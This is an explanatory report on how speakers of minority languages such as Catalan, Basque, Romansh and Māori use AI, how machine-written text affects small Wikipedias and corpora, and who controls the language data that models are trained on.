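Catalan speakers can use AI in their own language, but there are no good figures on how much they do. Accent Obert's *PUNT i ACCENT* (2026), from the foundation that runs the .cat internet domain, reports that all 12 leading commercial chatbots can converse in written Catalan. Only four officially list it as supported, and three can hold a spoken conversation in it. The foundation found no systematic data on how much people use Catalan with AI or whether they are abandoning it when they do so, so it is developing more than 20 indicators for Catalan in digital technology.

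The closest figure to AI use is for device settings. Accent Obert estimates that homes, companies and institutions in the Catalan-speaking parts of Spain have between 26 and 33 million computers, phones and tablets, and that one in five has Catalan as its preferred language. *Primer va ser el punt. Ara toca posar-hi l'accent* (Abellà, 2026) cites an official survey in which 32.6% of people in Catalonia use Catalan more than any other language. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the device estimate also covers Valencia and the Balearic Islands. Device settings also don't show which language people use with AI, since someone whose phone is set to Spanish can still write to a chatbot in Catalan.

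Language settings matter anyway, because technology companies use them to judge demand. According to Accent Obert, companies see few devices set to Catalan and conclude that few customers want it, although many more people speak it. The foundation and three other organisations are running a campaign to get people to switch their devices to Catalan, and they report that the share has begun to rise.

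Surveys of young Welsh and Basque speakers have asked about social media, where the quality of a language model is irrelevant. The BBC's *Young people using English over Welsh on social media* reports on a survey of about 1,600 young people in Wales, a large majority of whom communicated mainly in English on social media, even with other Welsh speakers. There are exceptions, such as a 16-year-old the BBC met at a Welsh-language festival, who has a group chat in Welsh with his friends. But the Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people* describes the same tendency offline, with young people much more likely to speak Welsh to teachers than to friends or family.

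In an online survey of young people in the Basque Autonomous Community, 36.2% said they used Basque on social media and 96.2% said they used Spanish. Only 9.6% used Basque more than any other language on these platforms, according to *Euskararen Eguna*, a publication of the region's youth observatory, Gazteen Euskal Behatokia. The share was 18.7% in the province of Gipuzkoa and 3.6% in Araba. About three-quarters of the region's 16- to 24-year-olds can speak Basque, so most of those who know it mainly use another language on social media.

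Basque speakers could use the language more with AI than they do on social media, if their audience is the main reason they write in Spanish there. A teenager who posts in Basque excludes followers who don't know it, but a chatbot conversation has no other readers.

### Downloads, requests and people

Sovereign projects usually publish figures for downloads or computer requests, but neither measures how many people use the models in a minority language. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the Swiss model passed four million downloads in its first year. Apertus's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of more than a hundred adapted versions and at least 70 outside deployments, or about one deployment for every 57,000 downloads. He surely doesn't know of every deployment, but one organisation can also download the same files many times, and many people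 delete a model after trying it once.

The deployments provide little evidence about the use of Romansh. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. When Swissinfo spoke to Liip, the digital agency had tested Apertus in a search tool for Zurich residents but hadn't yet used it in work for clients. A count of Romansh speakers who return to Apertus each month would be more useful than the download total, but there doesn't seem to be one yet.

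India's Bhashini publishes much larger numbers. In January 2025 it was handling more than 100 million "inferences" a month, and its app had over 700,000 downloads, according to *Bhashini, India's language translation app, reaches 100 million monthly inferences* (Harshit, 2025). That is about 143 inferences per download that month, so most of the traffic probably came from websites and other services that use Bhashini in the background. By March 2026 Bhashini was handling more than 15 million inferences a day and supplying over 500 government websites, according to India's public broadcaster, News On AIR (2026).

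An inference is one run of a model, and a single question can require several. Suppose a woman asks about her pension in spoken Santali and the service looks up the answer in English. One model turns her speech into text and another translates it into English. Two more runs translate the answer into Santali and turn it into speech, which makes four inferences. If every request worked like this, 15 million inferences would amount to 3.75 million questions.

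Even the totals are hard to reconcile. In February 2026, India's Press Information Bureau reported a total of over 4 billion so far, while *Digital India Bhashini Division enables availability of advanced AI models*, a trade report from around the same time, put it at more than 6 billion. At 15 million a day, the extra 2 billion would have taken more than four months to accumulate.

About 250,000 people a year use Bhashini's translation on the Indian government's online complaints portal, which accepts complaints in 22 languages, according to a January 2025 statement from the Press Information Bureau. This is one of the smallest Indian figures, but it is also the best because it counts people who completed a real task. It would be more informative if the government published separate totals for Hindi and Santali.

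| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Apertus: over 4 million downloads | Copies of the model's files, including repeat downloads |
| Apertus: at least 70 deployments | Outside uses known to the team, in any language |
| Bhashini: over 15 million inferences a day | Runs of a model, often several for one request |
| Bhashini app: over 700,000 downloads | Downloads of the app, whether or not people kept using it |
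| Indian complaints portal: about 250,000 a year | People who used the translation service, in all languages together |

### Why people choose the dominant language

Poor quality is the most obvious reason, and both Microsoft studies are consistent with it. But many of the languages that models handle badly are spoken in countries where secondary schools and offices use English or French, so it is hard to separate the effect of quality from that of schooling in these studies. The social media surveys also show that people choose the dominant language even when quality isn't an issue. Better models may be necessary before people will use a minority language with AI, but they won't always be enough.

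Habit probably explains some of the rest. Someone who began using ChatGPT in English in 2023, when its Papiamentu was poor, may never have tried Papiamentu again. The experienced students in Curaçao preferred English, which fits this explanation, although they may have had other reasons. Welsh teenagers who write to each other in English are a clearer case, because the people they write to could answer in Welsh.

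There is good evidence that the language of school and work influences which language people use with AI for formal tasks. Copilot users in poorer countries mostly wanted help with schoolwork, and Basque speakers used translation most where they had to produce Basque. This explanation is less useful for requests for recipes, jokes or advice about a boyfriend. People might use their home language more for these, as the students in Curaçao may have done when they talked about food.

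Default settings are the least tested explanation. The Catalan figures show that many devices are set to Spanish, but not whether their owners chose Spanish or just left the default unchanged. In Curaçao, every conversation opened in English, so there was no comparison with conversations that opened in another language. A developer could easily test the effect of defaults by greeting half of its Catalan-speaking users in Catalan and the other half in Spanish, then comparing which language each group used a month later.

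Finally, weak literacy in the minority language may lead people to type in the dominant one. Aruban schools teach in Dutch and offer Papiamento only as a subject, while primary schools in Curaçao teach in Papiamentu. If literacy matters, students from Aruba should type the language less than students from Curaçao with similar habits at home. Bush and colleagues had too few Arubans to check this properly. Spoken tools avoid the problem. Bhashini offers voice services in 22 languages, partly for people who find reading and typing difficult.

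These explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a model became as good in the minority language as in the dominant one:

| Main reason for using the dominant language | What would happen if quality became equal |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | Use of the minority language would rise soon after people noticed the improvement |
| Habit | Existing users would hardly change, but new users might start in the minority language |
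| School and work | Use would rise mainly where schools and employers require the minority language |
| Default settings | Little would change until the menus and opening messages did |
| Weak literacy | People would speak the minority language to AI more, but type it little more than before |

A speaker can have several reasons for not using AI in their own language, so improving the AI's quality may help fewer people than complain about it. Suppose 60 Javanese speakers use a chatbot in Indonesian and say that its Javanese is bad. If 35 of them also find Javanese hard to write, a perfect text model would remove the only obstacle for the remaining 25. Adding good speech recognition could bring in the other 35.

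Of the five explanations, school and work probably matter most for formal writing, while habit and weak literacy may matter more in private conversation. Regional projects therefore have an advantage over technology companies that only add a language. The Basque Government can fund a model, have school tablets start in Basque, and set homework that requires the language. A company that adds Javanese to its chatbot can improve the chatbot's Javanese and change its default language, but it can't decide what Indonesian schools teach.

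## Does AI-written text narrow or damage a small language?

People who use AI in a small language read, and often publish, text that no speaker wrote. This could harm the language in three ways. Readers may take a model's errors for correct usage. A model may produce everyone's text in one standard variety or style, making others rarer. Developers may also train later models on earlier models' output, including its mistakes. There is plenty of evidence that bad text exists, and some that AI makes people's writing more alike. Nobody has yet shown that either has changed how a community speaks.

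### How software filled small Wikipedias

Software was writing articles in small languages long before ChatGPT. Volunteers run programs called bots, which fill in a sentence pattern with details from a database, such as a village's name, district and population. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reviewed research on several minority-language editions. The Low German edition grew from 27,342 articles in January 2018 to 85,467 in March 2021, while its active users increased only from 52 to 70. Bots had created more than half the articles in every edition examined except Ladin. The reviewer later learned that the research's publisher had a poor reputation but thought the work still had merit.

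A person usually writes the sentence pattern a bot uses, so the articles can be both grammatical and dull. The researcher worried that thousands of very short articles make a language look second-rate.

Machine translation is riskier because a speaker of the language may never have read the sentences. Wikipedia has a tool that drafts a translation for a volunteer to correct. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in many languages for signs of this tool or of bots. It flagged 13.3% overall and 7% or fewer in most European editions, but 44 of 106 in Swahili (41.5%). Careful translators use the tool too, so a flagged article isn't necessarily bad. Excluding the flagged articles hardly changed how much the editions differed in their treatment of religion.

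Volunteers who know the languages have given more pessimistic estimates. In September 2025, the journalist Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review that volunteers working in four African languages thought 40–60% of the articles in their Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. These volunteers were trying to clean up the editions and had not formally audited them.

### Why the Greenlandic edition closed

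Greenlandic Wikipedia began in 2003 and had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over running it around 2021. Judah reports that Wehr found almost none were written by Greenlandic speakers. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles, but people kept pasting in machine translations, and he eventually proposed closing the edition.

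On 12 September 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee, the volunteers who approve and close editions, agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. In its decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee said that early experimental translation software and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate had "frequently produced nonsense". It also said that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades and that people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. The committee moved the remaining content to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop new editions.

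The lack of writers mattered at least as much as the software. An edition with 20 active Greenlandic speakers could have deleted the nonsense as it arrived. Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador with far fewer speakers, got its own edition in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), the project was dormant for years until a group revived it by organising the community and training people to edit.

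The committee wrote of a "risk of harm" to Greenlandic but gave no example of actual harm. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, and most children in Greenland learn it at home, so a bad encyclopedia is unlikely to affect how they speak.

### Phrasebooks for learners

Learners are easier to mislead because they can't tell when a sentence is wrong. In December 2024 the Montreal Gazette reported on machine-written guides to Abenaki, an Indigenous language of Quebec and New England with very few fluent speakers. Judah later found error-filled AI-written books for learners of Inuktitut, Cree and Manx for sale on Amazon. Richard Compton, a linguist in Montreal, reviewed an Inuktitut phrasebook and told him it was "complete nonsense".

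Nobody seems to have counted how many of these books exist or how many people have bought them. The danger is greatest for languages like Abenaki, which depend on adults learning from books and classes. Someone who buys a bad Spanish phrasebook will soon hear real Spanish, but an Abenaki learner may live hundreds of miles from anyone who could correct them, and may one day teach the mistakes to a child.

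People can do the same damage without AI. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written about a third of Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with altered spellings. This took him years, but a chatbot can produce a phrasebook in minutes. Better models should make outright nonsense rarer, at least in languages with enough text to learn from.

Some foreign influence is too slight for most readers to notice. Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, cite a 2023 finding by Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues that the grammar of larger languages affects how a model handles smaller ones. Spanish speakers usually leave out the pronoun in "I speak", for instance, but the multilingual model tested was more likely than a model trained only on Spanish to keep it, as English does. The study covered Spanish and Greek, which have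 far more text than most minority languages.

### Romansh and its unpopular standard

A model can also narrow a language by writing good text in a variety the model's users don't speak. Romansh speakers have long argued about this problem. Romansh has five regional varieties, and one of them, Puter, has been a written language since 1552. Giuseppe Gangale gave another, Sutsilvan, its modern spelling only in the 1940s, and his choices were controversial.

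In 1982 the linguist Heinrich Schmid devised Rumantsch Grischun as a common written form of Romansh. He compared the regional varieties and chose the words and endings that most readers would understand. The Swiss government and the canton of Graubünden could then publish one Romansh version of a law or tax form instead of five, and this official use caused relatively little trouble.

In 2003 the cantonal parliament decided to print new Romansh schoolbooks only in Rumantsch Grischun, the common written form, and from 2007 about 40 municipalities began teaching children to read and write in it. Many parents objected that school was replacing the Romansh their children spoke at home. Opponents organised in 2011, and at the end of that year the parliament agreed to print schoolbooks in the regional varieties again. Many of the municipalities then went back to teaching in those varieties. According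 to Vamvas and colleagues, most Romansh speakers learn to write only their own variety and at best can read Rumantsch Grischun.

A model that defaults to Rumantsch Grischun could bring it back into classrooms that have given it up. Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted towards that standard when writing Surmiran and Sutsilvan, and its Puter was slightly closer to human-written Vallader, the variety used lower in the same valley.

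A teacher in a Sutsilvan village might ask such a model for a worksheet on glaciers. She would get readable Romansh, correct the words she notices and hand it out. The children would then see the common form in print more often than their own, though nobody had decided that they should. Sursilvan is better protected because it has far more speakers and plenty of books for pupils to read. Nobody has measured whether any of this is happening.

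### Dialect in South Tyrol

In South Tyrol, about 300,000 people use a German dialect as their main everyday language. They also use it to write to each other on WhatsApp and social media. They write formal texts in standard German, which they speak mainly at school and with German tourists and regard as slightly foreign.

*Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026), a study of South Tyrolean and Kurdish varieties, describes two ways in which the standard language influences written dialect. People borrow the standard's spelling habits when they write dialect, and models have learned from far more standard German than dialect. When Platzgummer asked several chatbots the title question, South Tyrolean for "Do you understand me?", they answered yes, but that is poor evidence that they understand the dialect. South Tyrolean has no language code of its own in the catalogues developers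 use, so tests usually treat it as Bavarian, if they include it at all.

Platzgummer and colleagues leave open whether AI will strengthen standard German. They point out that more people accept a standard as the "best" form of a language than use it, so models might reproduce dialect if enough people write in it. Their paper offers an argument and two case studies but doesn't test this.

They also cite a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects in seven countries, who cared more about tools that understand dialect than tools that produce it, and more about speech than text. If South Tyroleans feel the same, many would be content to talk to a chatbot in dialect and read its answer in standard German. This would spare them bad imitations of their dialect, but only their half of the conversation would be in dialect.

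### What a standard is good for

Small languages often need a standard, as Basque did for its schools and publishing. Chang warns that AI could make Hakka more uniform but accepts that shared conventions help with teaching and communication.

The Basque standard probably met less resistance in schools than the Romansh one partly because so many pupils came from Spanish-speaking homes and had no Basque dialect to lose. Romansh schools imposed a new written form on children who already spoke another kind of Romansh. A Basque model that writes the standard therefore uses the language of most pupils' schoolbooks, while a Romansh model that writes the standard uses a variety most pupils never write. Speakers of either language should be able to get another variety on request, which is possible only if the model has learned it.

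### Experiments on lost variation

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether AI makes people write more alike, covering over 880,000 texts in seven datasets. The researchers first scored the complexity of the writing in Reddit stories, local American news and computer science abstracts. The monthly variance of those scores, a measure of how much texts differ from each other, fell in all three after ChatGPT appeared. Growth in AI use predicted later declines in variance in the stories and abstracts but not in the news. Other changes over the same years could have contributed to the declines.

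Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Sourati and colleagues had three models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed nearly the same, but the variance usually fell, with significant reductions of 21–50%. When Llama 3 rephrased the stories, their variance halved from 0.0091 to 0.0045. However, Llama's grammar corrections seemed to make the abstracts more varied.

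In other texts, AI rewriting also removed clues to who the writer was. Software that predicted authors' age groups scored 0.351 on the originals and 0.260 on the rewritten versions, when random guessing would score 0.244. A polishing tool might also remove words that reveal a speaker's village or generation, since these are similar clues.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied suggestions that appear while people type. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email requesting leave. GPT-4o gave suggestions to 65 of them. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means identical. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6%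 of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the leave email, which mentions no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

The Indian texts moved towards the American style more than the reverse. People writing about Diwali without AI described the worship of the goddess Lakshmi, while those using AI wrote more about family gatherings and warmth. But AI also made the Indian participants' vocabulary more varied, raising it to the American level. A tool can therefore broaden each person's vocabulary while making the writing of different groups harder to tell apart.

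Repeatedly training models on AI-written text can reduce variety even if people don't change how they write. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), researchers trained each new version of a model on text from the previous one, for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The models' text became less diverse in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. This was an early result with a small model, and the researchers deliberately added no new human writing.

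None of these experiments tested an endangered or minority language. The effect could be stronger in a language the model handles poorly, because its output draws on fewer expressions. It could also be weaker if few people use AI in that language. Chang treats the studies as evidence that the mechanism is plausible but says they don't establish the same effect for Hakka.

### How little it takes to outnumber the speakers

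Suppose one enthusiast pastes 20 machine-translated articles a day into a Wikipedia edition. The table shows how long those articles would take to make up half, and then nine-tenths, of the edition if nobody deleted any articles or added others.

| Articles written by people | Until half are machine-made | Until 90% are machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 days | 4.5 months |
| 27,000 | 3.7 years | 33 years |
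| 7 million (about the size of English Wikipedia) | 960 years | 8,600 years |

Bots work faster. Low German gained 58,125 articles in just over three years, or about 50 a day.

Counting articles rather than words can exaggerate the problem. If the new Low German articles averaged 40 words and the older ones 200, the new ones would make up 68% of the articles but only 30% of the words. But chatbots can also write long articles. At its 2025 price, Gemini 2.5 Flash could generate 140 million words of Romansh for about $700, assuming two tokens per word. That is as many words as researchers collected to train the small Romansh model.

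Text like this already reaches the collections that developers use to train models. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a large web collection in 101 languages. At least 29.8% of the documents, or 42,765, appeared to be machine translations, mostly from websites that automatically translate every page into many languages. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. A developer who downloaded the Yiddish part without checking it would get mostly machine translations and Hebrew.

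Rare words are the most likely to be lost when a model is trained on machine-written text. Suppose a local word for a hay barn occurs in one text in a thousand, and a model writes 500 new texts with the word at the same rate. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.999^500, or 61%. A later model trained only on those 500 texts would then have no examples of the word. With 5,000 texts, the chance of losing it is under 1%. A small corpus therefore loses rare words faster than a large one, even if the model makes no errors.

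*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, argues that low-resource languages are especially exposed to this kind of loss, known as model collapse. Their words and constructions are already rare in the data, and developers who are short of text are tempted to add synthetic text, which makes the shortage of real examples harder to fix.

The calculation about the barn assumes that machine text replaces human text. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models didn't collapse when synthetic text was added to the original data rather than replacing it. If a language has 140 million words written by people, developers can keep using them, whatever else appears online. The loss is most likely if developers can no longer tell which text people wrote.

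### What has helped

Labels are the simplest way to keep human and machine text apart. Wikipedia's translation tool marks each article it helps to create, which let researchers count the Swahili ones. But the mark is in the article's editing history, so it is lost when someone copies only the text. Sellers of fake phrasebooks have no reason to add a label.

Developers can also use software to remove doubtful text. For *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), Google researchers trained a translation model partly on its own output. They then repeated the training after discarding sentences that changed too much when translated into another language and back, or that seemed to be in the wrong language. This made almost no difference for most languages, but translation improved greatly for Greenlandic and for Nigerian Pidgin, whose data had become mixed with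 African American English. Errors therefore don't grow in every language, and a fairly simple filter helps in some of the worst cases.

Filters make mistakes, especially with closely related varieties. When Vamvas and colleagues ran software for identifying Romansh varieties on text by professional translators, it labelled about a fifth of the Puter text as Vallader. A developer who relied on it would throw away genuine Puter text, which is already scarce.

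Fluent speakers are better judges, if there are enough of them. The Wikipedia in Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers, has several thousand articles, and Judah reports that a fluent speaker has checked each one. Greenlandic has over a hundred times as many speakers, but its Wikipedia had only one active administrator. Platzgummer and colleagues caution that reviewers can become language police who accept only their own way of speaking as authentic.

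Collecting text and recordings in a particular variety has produced the clearest gains, as with the small Romansh model that outperformed Gemini. Platzgummer and colleagues report that Ducceschi and Franzini trained OpenAI's speech recognition software on local recordings in South Tyrol and cut its word error rate from 56% to 12%. Archivists are using the retrained software to transcribe old recordings into standard German, which makes dialect speech easier to find but doesn't add any written dialect.

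Synthetic text can still be useful where little other text exists. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes software that extracts sentences, word lists and rules from linguists' grammar books and turns them into training examples. Its three test languages include Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect from the upper end of the Sursilvan area. *LexC-Gen* (2024), which generated training text from bilingual dictionaries, found that models needed fewer human-translated examples than generated ones to do well. Its developers called for more spending on human work in these languages and warned against treating generated text as a substitute.

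## Who controls the recordings, texts and models?

Text and recordings from real speakers have produced the clearest improvements in models for small languages. Those speakers often have no say in what happens to the material. A government might train a national model on a minority's radio archive without asking anyone from the minority. The country would then depend less on American companies, but the minority would have no more control over its language than if one of those companies had taken the archive.

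### Whose sovereignty?

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* uses political scientist Stephen Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses a country's borders, effective authority inside the country, the exclusion of foreign powers, and recognition by other states. Governments that promote national language models often want to exclude foreign influence. South Koreans, for example, became more eager to build their own models after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan.

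Minority communities' claims are usually about who has authority within the country. In 1998 First Nations in Canada set out the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), asserting a right to govern data about themselves against the claims of the federal government. Community data sovereignty applies this kind of claim to language, so that the community rather than the state decides how others use its recordings and texts.

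Supporters of the idea object to what they call data colonialism, in which outsiders profit from Indigenous information while the community neither controls it nor benefits. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance drew up the CARE principles in response, according to *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on Indigenous knowledge in academic writing. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

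Suppose a university holds tapes of a storyteller recorded in the 1970s. The copyright may belong to the university or to the linguist who made the tapes. Under the CARE principles, the university would ask the storyteller's community before letting anyone train a speech model on the tapes. It would also make sure the community benefited, and leave out a ceremonial story if people objected. The principles aren't law, so the university doesn't have to follow them. Spano and Zhang (2025), legal researchers at McGill University, argue that existing law gives Indigenous communities only limited protection for such heritage.

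### Te Hiku Media keeps its recordings

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology organisation that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It has built up an archive of broadcasts since 1990 and wanted software to transcribe them, which meant collecting recordings matched with exact text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read phrases aloud and produced over 300 hours of speech.

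Speakers gave their voices under the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, which allows Te Hiku to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. Tanner and Kerry (2025) report in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* that Te Hiku later turned down Lionbridge, an American translation company that offered $45 an hour in a deal for hundreds of hours of annotated Māori audio. If the price was per hour of audio, 300 hours would have brought in only $13,500. Te Hiku won far more in public funding, receiving NZ$13 million for its language platform, according to a 2019 report by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

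*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku's own staff improved the software. They increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and switched to a newer type of model, and the share of words the software got wrong fell from 27% to 10%.

One version made fewer errors than its predecessor, but Te Hiku refused to release it. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like "hakamua". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English they had added caused these errors, because English *h* sounds are normally written with an *h*. They added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variety and over 500 hours of synthetic data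 that switched between languages. This largely fixed the spelling and reduced the overall error rate.

In this case, community control clearly affected quality, because the reviewers answered to the five tribes and could stop a release that misrepresented them. But a company could have caught the same mistake by giving Māori reviewers the same power.

The public broadcaster, RNZ, also opened its archive for AI development for the first time because of Te Hiku's record. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions. Te Hiku may not make money from the recordings or reuse them in ways the parties haven't agreed to, and it gets only unrestricted material that RNZ has already broadcast. The parties will also check how well the tools handle dialect.

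A licence binds only people who accept it. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku could do little but protest. Māori also disagree about who is exploiting the language. Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, argues that Māori have commercialised it themselves, for instance by charging for an online dictionary.

### Estonia offers its texts to everyone

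Estonian officials are more worried that technology companies will ignore their language than that they will exploit it. *Advancing Language Resources*, by Uiboaed and Aedmaa, reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language had collected 8.03 billion words for its national corpus, 54% of its target. The institute has distributed the corpus under a licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially, if they credit the source. Liisa Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs, argued in a presentation that training a model costs billions, so Estonia's only option is to cooperate with those who can pay.

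In 2025 her ministry announced that Meta would be the second AI developer to get access, as ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words* reported. After that, according to Eesti Elu, the prime minister, Kristen Michal, and the culture minister, Heidy Purga, objected to giving away media archives "lightly and for free", and the ministry changed its press release to say that Meta was only "interested" in the corpus. The institute's director, Arvi Tavast, said that Estonia had been trying since 2020 to persuade the big developers to use its data, "so far, without success".

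Tavast's remark shows that Estonia has little bargaining power. Eight billion words is a lot of Estonian but well under 1% of the text used to train a large commercial model, so Meta has little reason to pay for it. Estonia could refuse to share the corpus, but that would probably hurt Estonians who already use foreign chatbots the most.

Parties other than the government also have claims to the data. In ERR News' *EKI*, Tavast admitted that it was hard to determine who owned it. Journalists and publishers may want payment even if the state is willing to give the texts away. *Eesti keele digitaalne päästeoperatsioon* (Vare, 2026) reports that dialects still lack broad digital support, so their speakers gain less than speakers of standard Estonian.

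Open licences are much less popular among Indigenous language activists. In his workshop slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona (2022) compared putting recordings in an open collection with taking artefacts for museums in the 18th century. He argued that privileged groups can benefit more from open goods because they have the money and engineers to exploit them. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, adds that when a company has taken language data without proper consent, an open licence can compound the harm by letting anyone reuse the data.

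The two positions suit different circumstances. Estonian is the language of a state, and most children in Estonian-speaking families learn it at home, so Estonia can risk sharing a collection of mostly published text. Te Hiku's archive contains recordings of identifiable elders speaking a language that outsiders spent more than a century trying to suppress.

### China builds models while schools use the languages less

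In 2024 researchers at Peking University published MC², a collection of text in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian. The same year a team at Minzu University of China in Beijing released TiLamb, a Tibetan model based on Meta's Llama 2. Both teams are at state universities, and their papers give the usual reason for such work, a shortage of data and tools in these languages.

Chinese schools have meanwhile been moving to Mandarin. In September 2020 Inner Mongolia began replacing Mongolian textbooks in three subjects with national Mandarin ones, and many parents kept their children at home in protest. In 2021 the education ministry told kindergartens in minority areas to use Mandarin. United Nations experts said in 2023 that about a million Tibetan children were in state boarding schools that taught mainly in Mandarin. The Chinese government rejects the criticism and says attendance is voluntary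 and that the schools also teach Tibetan.

There is also evidence that police and security services want this technology. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company, had supplied police in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, with equipment for collecting voice patterns. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that state-backed researchers were developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor public opinion. Tibetan language models aren't necessarily surveillance tools, and some of the people building them may hope to help Tibetan survive.

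No good public figures show how many Tibetans use these models or what they use them for, but a chatbot is unlikely to make up for years of schooling in Mandarin. Tibetan speakers also have no safe way to refuse, just as the Manegacha speakers Roche studied have no way to demand services.

### Who speaks for Irish, Guaraní or Inuktitut?

*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI*, published in *AI and Society* in May 2026, compares AI initiatives for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut. It is a critical review that uses theories of data colonialism and Indigenous data sovereignty to assess whether the projects extracted data, obtained consent, represented the culture properly and left ownership with the community. Some practices reproduced colonial relations, while others gave communities more power. The article concludes that real community control is vital for revitalising a language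 as well as for ethical AI.

For the four languages, it can be hard to say who "the community" is. For Irish, it could be the Gaeltacht families or everyone who claims to know the language. In Paraguay, Guaraní is an official language that most people speak, and most of those speakers don't consider themselves Indigenous. In Nunavut, a mostly Inuit territory in northern Canada, the elected government has worked with Microsoft and Meta on Inuktitut, so speakers may be consulted even when an outside company is involved. Tanner and Kerry still found it unclear whether communities in Meta's programme would be able to access the data collected from them.

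The review's method is well suited to its conclusion about ethics, but its conclusion about revitalisation needs other evidence. Examining how projects treat people can't show whether that treatment leads more parents to speak the language to their children.

### Sovereignty as a product

Even a state or community that owns its data usually has to buy or borrow everything else. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (January 2026) argues that chip and cloud companies have turned sovereignty into a product, which lets them define what it means. Microsoft and Amazon offer "sovereign" clouds that keep European data in Europe, but American law may still oblige the companies to hand it over.

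Nvidia's NeMo software is free to download, but using it in a finished service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year, or $36,000 a year for eight chips. Engineers trained on NeMo may also find it harder to move to another supplier. Te Hiku uses NeMo, so the station controls its recordings but not all of its tools.

The paper compares this with oil in the Middle East, where countries that nationalised their oil still depended on foreign companies for expertise because local workers had learned to operate the machinery but not to design it. The comparison has limits, which the paper partly acknowledges. Oil companies came to extract a local resource, whereas AI companies say they are bringing the resource with them. A government can also switch from one open model to another far more easily than it can replace an oilfield.

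The paper is more convincing about labour. It cites a report that Scale AI, which hires people to label training data, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. A company can make a model more inclusive while paying very little to the people who supply the language.

Yet small language communities often need outside help. Complete independence is too expensive for most countries, as Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* points out, and even further out of reach for a village. Refusing help also has drawbacks for speakers. IBM and the University of São Paulo paused work on a writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil, because of concerns about exposing the language and culture online. Tanner and Kerry accept such concerns but note that withholding a language also denies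 its speakers translation and editing tools.

Some communities are trying to set terms for the use of their data. Under the Esethu licence, which Tanner and Kerry describe, African-owned organisations can use a dataset commercially for free, while others must pay. This helps if the buyer needs the dataset and obeys the licence, but Estonia's experience suggests that many buyers don't need such a dataset.

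### Steven Bird's objection

The linguist and computer scientist Steven Bird thinks much language technology targets the wrong languages. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), he separates about 500 "institutional" languages, which have standard spelling and schooling, from about 6,500 mainly oral ones. Speakers of the oral languages normally use a contact language, such as English, with outsiders. Bird would build translation and speech recognition for the contact languages and stop collecting ever more data from the oral languages.

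Bird illustrates the problem with a woman in Switzerland who wants to learn traditional cooking from her grandmother in Nigeria. An acquaintance suggested a translation app. To train one, somebody would have to record private family conversations, choose among more than 20 dialects of Yoruba, and find translations for ingredients that have no English name. But the woman already mixed some Yoruba into her English and wanted to learn more. Bird would prefer a tool that suggests a word when the woman is stuck and otherwise leaves her and her grandmother to talk to each other.

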